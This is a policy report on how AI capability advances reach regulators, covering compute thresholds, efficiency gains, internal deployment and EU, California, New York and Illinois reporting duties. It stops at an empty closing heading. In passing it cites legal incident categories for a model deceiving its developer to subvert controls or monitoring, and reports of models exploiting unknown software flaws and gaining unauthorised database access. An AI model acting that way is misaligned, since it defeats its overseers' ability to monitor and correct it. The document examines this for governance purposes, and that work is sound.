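# Channels for reporting AI capability advances to oversight bodies, and what those bodies can verify

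## What these channels are and what they carry

Governments that supervise advanced AI must base their rules on assumptions about what the technology can do, what it costs to train and how fast it improves. AI developers are usually the first to learn that one of those assumptions no longer holds. An early-report channel is a way for an oversight body to learn of the change before an accident or a legal threshold forces anyone to report it. The report may come from the developer, a panel of scientists, an employee, or outsiders who have pieced together the evidence.

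In this report, an oversight body is a public or international institution, such as the European Union's AI Office, responsible for supervising AI development under a law or an agreement. A secretariat is the permanent staff that receives, sorts and checks reports for an expert panel or for the states party to an agreement.

### How a threshold goes out of date

Most AI-specific thresholds concern the size of a training run. Legislators want to reach frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes as the most capable of the general-purpose models on which other applications run. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes them as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Over time, a model can stop meeting the first definition but still meet the second,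 because it keeps its capabilities after newer models surpass it.

Training compute gives regulators a number, which neither definition does. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas test results require a model to test, and usage figures are available only after release.

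Barnett (2026) wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. In *The Closing Window*, he says a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and any model that a developer can train below the threshold stays harmless. He has an international ban in mind, but any milder rule that exempts small training runs also assumes that they are safe.

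Improvements in algorithmic efficiency undermine a compute threshold because they reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer whose best model took 2 × 10²⁶ finds a method that gets the same performance with a tenth of the compute. The next model of that quality takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and falls outside the law. The developer has broken no rule, and only people inside the company know that the law no longer covers a model legislators meant it to cover.

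How soon this happens is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. A tenfold saving would therefore take about 25 months at the slowest rate and less than seven at the fastest. A legislature could plan its revisions around the slowest rate but could hardly keep up with the fastest. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same position emerging across the later literature. Even a first filter needs to be updated, and whoever updates it has to be told when it is out of date.

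### Four kinds of capability advance

A capability advance is a technical change that lets AI systems do more, cost less to train or improve faster, whether or not harm has followed. There are four kinds, and regulators learn about them in very different ways, if at all.

The simplest kind of capability advance is a model gaining a new ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix yet exists, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Developers identify such abilities through capability evaluations, which are tests that score a model's performance on a set of tasks. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to get the model's best performance. A model can therefore score low because it lacks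 the ability or because the testers didn't elicit it well.

Another kind of advance is reaching the same ability with less training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better training methods and also knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one and gets comparable performance for substantially less compute, possibly below a regulatory threshold. Limits on chips would not necessarily stop such advances. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. A government that controls hardware would still need some way to learn about these advances.

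Performance can also rise without a new model when someone attaches better tools or spends more computation while the model is in use, which is called inference scaling. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts will produce at least one success about 87% of the time. *Beyond Training* lists repeated sampling alongside longer chains of reasoning, and notes that the cost sometimes matches that of a small training run. None of this computation counts toward training compute. Barnett argues that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of computation at use, only large clusters can supply it, and a government may already be watching those. That helps locate the activity, but an evaluation that testers ran a year ago on a smaller compute budget could still understate what the model can do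 now.

The last kind of advance is a speedup in research itself, and the factor by which it speeds up is called research acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for this at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research acceleration can matter even if no single model crosses a capability threshold. If progress doubles in speed, a threshold that officials review once a year becomes as outdated between reviews as it previously would have in two years.

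These kinds of advance contribute to one another. A model that has become better at programming can speed up research, and faster research leads to training methods that need less compute. A training-compute threshold, however, captures only advances that come with a larger training run.

### The path of a report

Five steps separate an AI capability advance from any response to it. A source notices the advance, a channel carries a report of it, staff sort the incoming reports, someone checks the claim, and the oversight body decides what to do.

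A source can report an advance only after noticing it, and developers do not always know what their models can do. OpenAI has written that limited, monitored internal use of one model showed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. That case concerned behaviour rather than capability, but evaluations can miss either. A source that notices an advance may also prefer not to report it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a long list of things developers should report, but concede that some of them, such as a shift of computing power toward internal use, could reveal research strategy and push rivals to accelerate. They propose sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publishing only summaries. Developers can avoid reporting more easily when they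 judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that worked this way and led to widespread "null compliance".

The person who needs a reporting channel may not have one. According to Bommasani and colleagues, many whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but an engineer who learns that training has become ten times cheaper has no lawbreaking to report. A channel that does exist can still carry too little information. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a survey of the rules on internal use, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that California's law, for example, gives the state summaries of risk but not the test data behind them.

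Much of the risk of losing a report arises when the recipient sorts incoming reports. The best evidence comes from systems for reporting harm in other fields, where Bommasani and colleagues found two opposite failures. Reporters sometimes stay silent even under a legal duty, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, while criteria that are too broad bury important reports under trivial ones. Staffing is also expensive, and the US cybersecurity agency's handling of mandatory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Reports of capability advances would presumably be far fewer, but each would take more expertise to read. Kolt and colleagues write that a government recipient needs information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. They also note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models,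 which are general-purpose models, entirely. An official sorting reports by the categories in such a draft would have no category for a report about a foundation model, even if it were the most important report of the year.

Checking means finding out whether what the source declared is true and whether the source left anything out. Two outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how checking can change an assessment. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's February account of the risks from automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it had problems of sample size and framing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition and appeared in November, 113 days after July 15, the date it concerned. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models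 of that date had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR had Anthropic's cooperation. A regulator without such cooperation faces what Kwon and Casper call a circular problem, because it needs information to conduct oversight but can compel disclosure of that information only through oversight. An official can demand documents about a model only after learning that the model exists.

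The decision can be wrong even if every earlier step goes right, because confirming an advance does not show how dangerous it is. Barnett admits that it is hard to translate benchmark results into risk, and that nobody can identify in advance the point after which restraint becomes impossible. He infers that governments should act early, before the signals are clearer. This is a good argument for measures that impose little burden and that a government can reverse, such as a request for more data or a fresh evaluation, but a weaker one for stopping a company's work because of a single report, since false alarms are likely when the danger is so hard to judge.

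### Weeks and months before release

All five steps take time, and the time available depends on when the first one happens. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues also count models that outsiders can use, if the developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data. The broader definition suits early reports better, because a model's effect on the pace of research continues after customers get access.

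Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis, but they have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies deploy models internally. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the leading companies, so outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a sense of its speed.

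Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. It later judged the model's cyberattack abilities too risky for general release, but the public had no system card until April 7, 42 days after staff got access. Government organisations were among the outside testers, so some officials may have known sooner.

Later models stayed internal for longer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. None was public when METR reported on November 5. These models also affected the estimate of the company's acceleration. The technical card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9 because it included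 newer models, as Infobae explains. The difference is small relative to METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but anyone using only public models would have relied on older data that showed less acceleration.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Once an open-weight model has a capability, restricting access to that capability becomes very hard because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If a closed model spends six weeks in internal use and its open equivalent follows four months after release, an oversight body told on the first day of internal use has about five and a half months to prepare, compared with four months if it is told at release. The four-month lag is an average for general ability, and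 a particular skill could spread faster or slower.

Periodic reporting is poorly suited to these intervals. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The reports at every major update are the part that matters for early warning. Mythos Preview was publicly announced 42 days after it entered internal use. Under a purely quarterly schedule, a model that entered internal use the day after a filing could be announced just as quickly, almost seven weeks before the next summary was due.

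## How early reports differ from incident and capability reporting duties

Incident and capability reporting duties are both legal obligations. The first requires a report of a harmful or dangerous event after it occurs or someone discovers it. The second requires a report of a model, or an assessment of it, when the model crosses a threshold or a set date arrives. Early-report channels differ from both because they do not depend on an event that a legislature defined in advance. For example, a researcher who finds a much cheaper way to train models could use such a channel even though no accident has occurred and there may be no new model to report.

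Most of the duties come from four jurisdictions. The EU's are in the AI Act and in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. California's are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A bill that replaced the act's text became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *S08828* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, described in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws reuse much of California's wording, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

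| | Incident reporting duty | Capability reporting duty | Early-report channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm; in the three states, also some deception by a model | A model crosses a threshold or reaches release, or a reporting date arrives | Someone notices a capability advance |
| Reporter | The developer; in the three states, members of the public may also report | The developer | A developer, expert, employee or outside observer |
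| Deadline | EU: without undue delay. California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All three states: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | EU notification: two weeks. EU Model Report: by release. State summaries of internal-use risk: every three months by default | Usually none |
| Recipient | EU: the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. States: a designated state office, plus the attorney general in Illinois | The European Commission's AI Office or the designated state office | Whichever oversight body the channel serves |
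| Evidence required | EU: relevant information and possible corrective measures. States: the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description | Proof that the model meets the threshold, a Model Report or a summary of risk assessments | Whatever the source has, which may be preliminary |
| Consequence of silence | Fines or civil penalties | Fines or civil penalties, with the Code binding only its signatories | Usually none |

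Incident deadlines are short, but they start only after an incident, so a company with 72 hours to report an injury may have known for a year that its model could cause one. Capability duties can start earlier, and the EU's can apply before a model has finished training, but there must still be a model to report on. Penalties make both kinds of duty harder to ignore than an informal request for information, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to work out exactly what the law requires and send only that.

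### What the law treats as an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most capable class of these models, to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

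Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does for companies that sign it. Once they learn that the model was involved in an incident, they have two days to submit an initial report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The three American states share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers:

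- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

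The definitions of two terms narrow this list considerably. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

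Deception is the only incident category that can apply before anyone is harmed, so it is the closest these duties come to early warning. But it covers how a model behaves toward its developer, and a model can become far more capable without deceiving anyone.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, and the report goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief, and the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The reasonable-belief standard matters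 because California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its internal investigation ended.

None of the states requires much evidence, so officials have little to check. A developer must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement". That is sensible for a first report during an emergency, and developers may file amendments later.

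California's penalty for a missed report is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of SB 315, the text before final passage, sets the same maximums. These penalties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report incidents, but the penalty provisions do not mention them.

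An AI agent might break into another company's database and copy customer records. Under the EU Code, its developer would have five days to report the breach if it was serious. In California, if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, the developer would have to report only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes. The state duties therefore don't cover some real incidents, and they are even further from covering a capability advance that involves no incident.

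### Capability duties in the EU and the states

The EU's main duty to report capabilities is the notification requirement in Article 52 of the AI Act. Under the act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission says the aim is to cover the most advanced models at any given time, so the set of models can change as the state of the art advances.

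The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Notice can therefore come before the model exists. *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the act, explains that this is because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power upfront. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out about the model anyway, it can designate the model as a systemic-risk model itself. The Commission can fine providers that breach these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026.

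Purely internal models are a weak point in the act. Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* shows that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer that intends to sell a model can hardly rely on that exclusion while training it, but one that trains a model only to speed up its own research might be able to.

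Signatories of the Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a much more detailed Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model's capabilities, how the company trained it, how it differs from the company's other models, and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and finish within 15 business days. The company must update the report when something materially undermines its argument for safety. Giving the model additional tools or more computation during use can be enough to require an update, so the report, unlike a compute threshold, can reflect capability gains made after training. With some exceptions, companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

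SB 53 contains two capability reporting duties. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. New York has the same duty, but its office must agree to any different schedule, and Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement. Illinois delays its requirements for published risk frameworks and annual independent audits until January 1, 2028, but sets no later date for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so those begin when the act takes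 effect in 2027.

The United States had a federal duty of this kind for nearly 15 months. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models that could threaten security. The companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training, say who held the model weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

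### A training method that needs a quarter of the compute

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a company confirms that a new training method needs only a quarter of the compute, so a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10²⁴. There has been no incident and there is no new model. Suppose also that the company already sells a model above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU Code, so every current regime described above covers it.

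On March 1 the company owes no report to anyone. The incident duties apply only when there has been harm or deception. Article 52 applies only when a company has a model that meets the condition or plans one that will, and the Code requires a Model Report for a model, not for a method. The states don't require transparency reports until a model is released. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that says nothing about its method hasn't made a false statement about it.

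The company could first report the method in its next quarterly summary of internal-use risk, due, say, on March 31. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models, but nothing requires it to include the method. If one of those models discovered the method, an assessment might discuss how far the company has automated its research, and the summary might then mention the discovery. If human researchers discovered it, the summary would not have even that reason to mention it.

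The company might also change its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company had been running its tests at every fourfold increase in training compute and decided to run them more often because each unit of compute now achieved more, it would have to publish and explain the change. But it could redact trade secrets, and a company that kept its testing schedule the same would have nothing to publish.

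Suppose the company uses the method in the summer to train a small model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that performs as well as an older model that took 10²⁵. Like the older model, the small one is below the EU's presumption and far below the states' threshold, so it needs no state transparency report. Article 52 is less straightforward, because the legal condition is high-impact capabilities and the compute figure only creates a presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* summary gives "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities" as the trigger. The company would therefore have to give notice of a small model that matched the most advanced models, whatever its compute. This one is well behind the company's own best model, so the company can reasonably conclude that it does not have to give notice.

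If the company sells the small model in the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act ordinarily requires it to keep technical documentation that includes the training methods and compute. The AI Office is entitled to request this documentation, which would show that the method exists. However, the company does not have to send it unless asked, and an official would need some reason to ask.

The company's next flagship model does trigger notification. On June 1 the company commits the chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the saving holds at that scale, the run will match what used to take 8 × 10²⁶. The company now knows that the model will exceed 10²⁵, so it must notify the Commission by June 15. The compute figure is enough to show that the model meets the condition. Unless the company volunteers more, officials will underestimate the run's effective compute by a factor of four.

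If training takes three months and the model then spends six weeks in internal use, it goes on sale around October 13. The Model Report is due by then, 226 days after the discovery, and must include a high-level description of the training method and an account of how the model differs from its predecessors. It is the first document in the sequence from which an oversight body should learn about the method. Executive Order 14110 might have led to an earlier report because it covered planned training, but it too applied only to companies with models above its threshold.

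The consequences are worse for models closer to the thresholds. After a fourfold saving, a developer can train any model that would once have taken up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP without reaching the EU's presumption, and any that would have taken up to 4 × 10²⁶ without exceeding the American threshold. Suppose a newcomer uses the method to build, with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model that would once have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶. It has to notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe. Under the state laws, however, it isn't a frontier developer and its model isn't a frontier model, so the efficiency gain has removed its incident duties as well as its capability duties, and it doesn't have to file a report if the model later injures someone. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but they do not require it.

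Lawmakers expected their definitions to become outdated. Article 51(3) of the AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the thresholds in response to developments such as algorithmic improvements, like the one in this example. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, starting on or before January 1, 2027. New York's office must include recommended updates in an annual report starting in 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same starting in 2029.

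All of these reviews depend on someone reporting new advances. California's department must consider input from academics, industry and others, but the statute doesn't require a developer that has found a fourfold saving to tell the department. In the example, the method arrives two months after the first Californian deadline and ten months before the next. Even then, the department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These are good reasons to keep a compute threshold, but keeping one makes it more important that the department learns when the number is wrong.

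### California's first year and the reports on internal use

SB 53 was meant to address a shortage of information. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford group regularly produced incident reports, and that the transparency scores the group gave companies had fallen on average over the year.

The most detailed guide to implementing the law is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published on November 10, 2026. It reports that hypothetical risks became documented ones in the year since the law passed, as models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. *Trust but Verify* supports the law's approach, in which companies design their own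 risk practices and disclose the evidence while government bodies check the claims, but calls it a first step. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

Incident information may be insufficient because a break-in that injures nobody, such as the unauthorised database access described earlier, can fall outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident. Singer and colleagues also identify how incident information is sorted as one of the design choices that will shape the system for years. Automated research is a different problem, because a company could be moving quickly towards it without any incident occurring. The internal-use summaries are the only regular filing to the state in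 which such progress might appear, and only if the company treats it as a catastrophic risk.

This study is better evidence about the law's design than about compliance with it. California has not yet published official figures on incidents. Its annual reports, which will contain anonymised and aggregated data, begin on January 1, 2027. Several of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome: one writer to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. According to the study, which discloses these moves, they completed the work before moving. The moves do not discredit the study's recommendations, but more independent people should assess how well the Office has performed.

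In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues found that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require companies to plan for and report on risks from internal use. They propose one standard that would satisfy all three. Companies would not have to write the same analysis several times, and officials could compare reports more easily. The reports would cover safeguards and remaining risks, with a set of indicators for each combination of risk factor and threat. Companies would send the indicators of insider threats to regulators confidentially.

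The proposal's most useful suggestion is that a developer write a report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in the report why the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic would have had to write one on Mythos Preview when internal use began. This goes well beyond the state statutes, which require only a summary of any existing assessments, by default every three months.

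It would still not cover the method in the example. Maheshwari and colleagues tie each report to a model, and they say that reporting can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest model in internal use. That is a sensible way to limit paperwork when the aim is to check whether a company's internal systems are safe. But a regulator checking whether its compute threshold still works needs to know about the small, cheap model, which the company could leave out of its reports.

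### Whether better duties would be enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that the duties need better drafting. If the law omits efficiency gains, a legislature can add them, for example by requiring large developers to report within two weeks any method that halves the compute needed for a given capability. Reports would follow a known format, and developers would face a penalty for not filing them. A separate early channel would add another office, another set of secrets to protect and perhaps many speculative reports, all to collect information that the law could require companies to provide.

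For the quarter-compute method, this objection is largely right. The company has a strong commercial reason to keep a fourfold saving secret, and a voluntary channel doesn't remove that reason. A duty to report large efficiency gains would probably produce more reports than an invitation, and the reports would go to the bodies already supposed to keep the thresholds current.

Such a duty is hard to draft, though. Researchers usually test a new method on small models first. If it cuts compute by a factor of four there but only 1.5 in a full-size run, whether the company has to report it depends on which result counts, and the company might not do the full-size run for months. Small improvements can also add up. Nine successive improvements that each save 15% leave the compute at 23% of its original level, a greater saving than the method in the example, though none of them comes close to halving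 it. A legislature could count cumulative savings instead, but it would then have to choose a starting date and a benchmark for "the same capability", and the benchmark would also become outdated.

The duty would also cover only the people it named. New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and all three state laws exempt companies that have never started training a model above 10²⁶ operations. Both groups can discover better training methods. Extending the duty to every university department and start-up would burden them heavily and produce few useful reports, while a channel that anyone may use places no burden on people with nothing to report. An employee of a large company may also notice an advance before management accepts that it meets the legal definition. Whistleblower protections matter here because a duty on the company doesn't give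 employees their own way to report.

The more basic difficulty is that whoever writes a reporting duty must know what companies should report. Someone who had read about algorithmic efficiency could write the two-week rule above, but it would not cover a new way of using computation after training, or a sudden speedup in research, unless the writer had thought of those too. A clause requiring companies to report "any other significant advance" would cover them, but a company would struggle to know when it had broken the clause, and a court would find violations hard to punish. Cautious companies might report everything while others reported nothing, the same two failures that Bommasani and colleagues found in other fields.

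Some defenders of SB 53 would object to early channels for a different reason. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, and reporting an advance that has harmed nobody might seem to depart from that approach. But the report itself restricts nothing, and a narrow law depends on having its boundaries in the right place. A law that covers only the most advanced models is no longer well targeted when a cheaper method produces equally capable models that fall outside it.

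A reporting duty is better where lawmakers can define an advance beforehand and measure it reasonably well, because it binds the companies with the most reason to stay silent. An early channel can accept reports that fit no existing definition, including those from which lawmakers learn what duty to write next. The EU has partly combined the two by allowing its scientific panel to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, even if the developer has filed nothing.

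## Early notices from developers to governments

A developer can tell a government about a capability advance long before any law requires it. Most detailed proposals for such notices date from 2024 and 2025, and they generally have the developer send sensitive details in confidence to a government body with technical staff. They differ mainly over when the developer sends the notice, which might be before training starts, when testing first reveals part of a dangerous ability, or when testing reveals all of it.

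### From finder to coordinator to defender

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) presents the most fully developed scheme, by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts while designing it. They based it loosely on how security researchers report software flaws, first to the people who can fix them and then to the public. They define a dual-use capability as a high level of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Defenders can sometimes benefit from the same capability.

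The finder is whoever first identifies the capability. This is often the developer's evaluation team, but it could be a contractor such as METR, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, an office that O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to establish in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, the organisations that can reduce the harm. For a biological capability, these might include the health department and companies that make DNA to order. The developer is usually a defender too, since it can tighten its security or postpone a release.

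The coordinator would sort reports consistently using a scale adapted from one that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies to software flaws. Each report would be assigned an action such as "track", "attend" or "act". O'Brien and colleagues recognise that people will interpret such categories differently unless they agree on rough numbers. For example, one official might call a capability high-risk if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, and another only at 1,000. The coordinator would then send the report to a standing working group led by an agency that knows the subject, so a report about nuclear weapons could go straight to a group led by the Department of Energy. No agency is an obvious choice to handle a report that a model can copy itself to other computers, so the coordinator would have to handle that one itself until it found a suitable agency.

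O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would at first need about $8 million a year to employ 15 staff and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That volume is plausible if most reports come from developers, since ten companies that each test five kinds of capability every quarter would produce 200 results a year. Members of the public could send many more reports, though of lower quality. The office would give known experts and companies an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue.

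In one of the paper's two worked examples, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA verifies the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer strengthens security around the model. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later a hostile state develops a similar model, and its attacks achieve very little.

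This is a favourable case, because the developer reports at once and the defenders can finish a remedy within a year. In the other, harder example, academic researchers testing a biological design tool before release discover that, with extra tuning, it can help design dangerous viruses. Officials have to confirm this in a laboratory, and many other groups could have a similar tool within six to 12 months. The proposed responses, which include vaccines and new ways to screen DNA orders, could easily take longer than that.

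The scheme would also miss some advances. A cheaper training method is not in itself a dangerous ability, so a finder would have nothing to report until someone had used the method to train a dangerous model. Several of the experts worried that small improvements could add up without any one of them seeming worth reporting. They thought governments would eventually also need to monitor developers continuously.

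### What a developer can send before training

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training as appropriate, and to share with trusted bodies, including their home governments, what they could not publish. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could share under that promise before a large training run begins. He doesn't expect the paperwork to be a great burden, because a company must already hold this information to plan the run.

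| Information | How a government could use it | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Have testers ready when training finishes | Depends on weighing public benefit against the risk that rivals change their own release plans |
| Expected compute | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Same weighing, since compute reveals costs |
| Training data | Look for warning signs, such as biological sequences | Same weighing, since good datasets give a company an advantage |
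| Expected capabilities and risks | Prepare for them before release | Same weighing |
| Location, owner and size of the computing cluster | Confirm that nobody is conducting a secret run | Full details for governments only, where publication would help attackers |
| Security measures | Judge whether the model is safe from theft, and offer help | A public statement that security is sufficient, with full details for governments |
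| Names of evaluators and the time they will have | Check afterwards whether the company kept to its plan | Belfield presents this mainly as a way to earn public trust |

The figures are more useful when officials compare them. Belfield points out that the length of a training run, its compute, the size of its dataset and the capability of the resulting model should be roughly in proportion. He bases this on scaling laws, the observed patterns in how performance improves as developers put more resources into training.

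Suppose a company says in its notice that 100,000 chips will run for 90 days, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the company declares a training run of only 10²⁶ FLOP, an official can ask what the other two-thirds of the computing power is for. If the company also expects the model to perform far better than earlier models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it may have found a more efficient training method. Officials would then learn of the possible method before the model existed, even if the notice didn't describe it.

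A company could defeat this check by understating the performance it expects. Even honest forecasts can be wrong, because training sometimes has unexpected results. Belfield therefore also wants companies to explain how they will monitor a model's capabilities during training and what would lead them to stop.

### Reporting part of a dangerous ability

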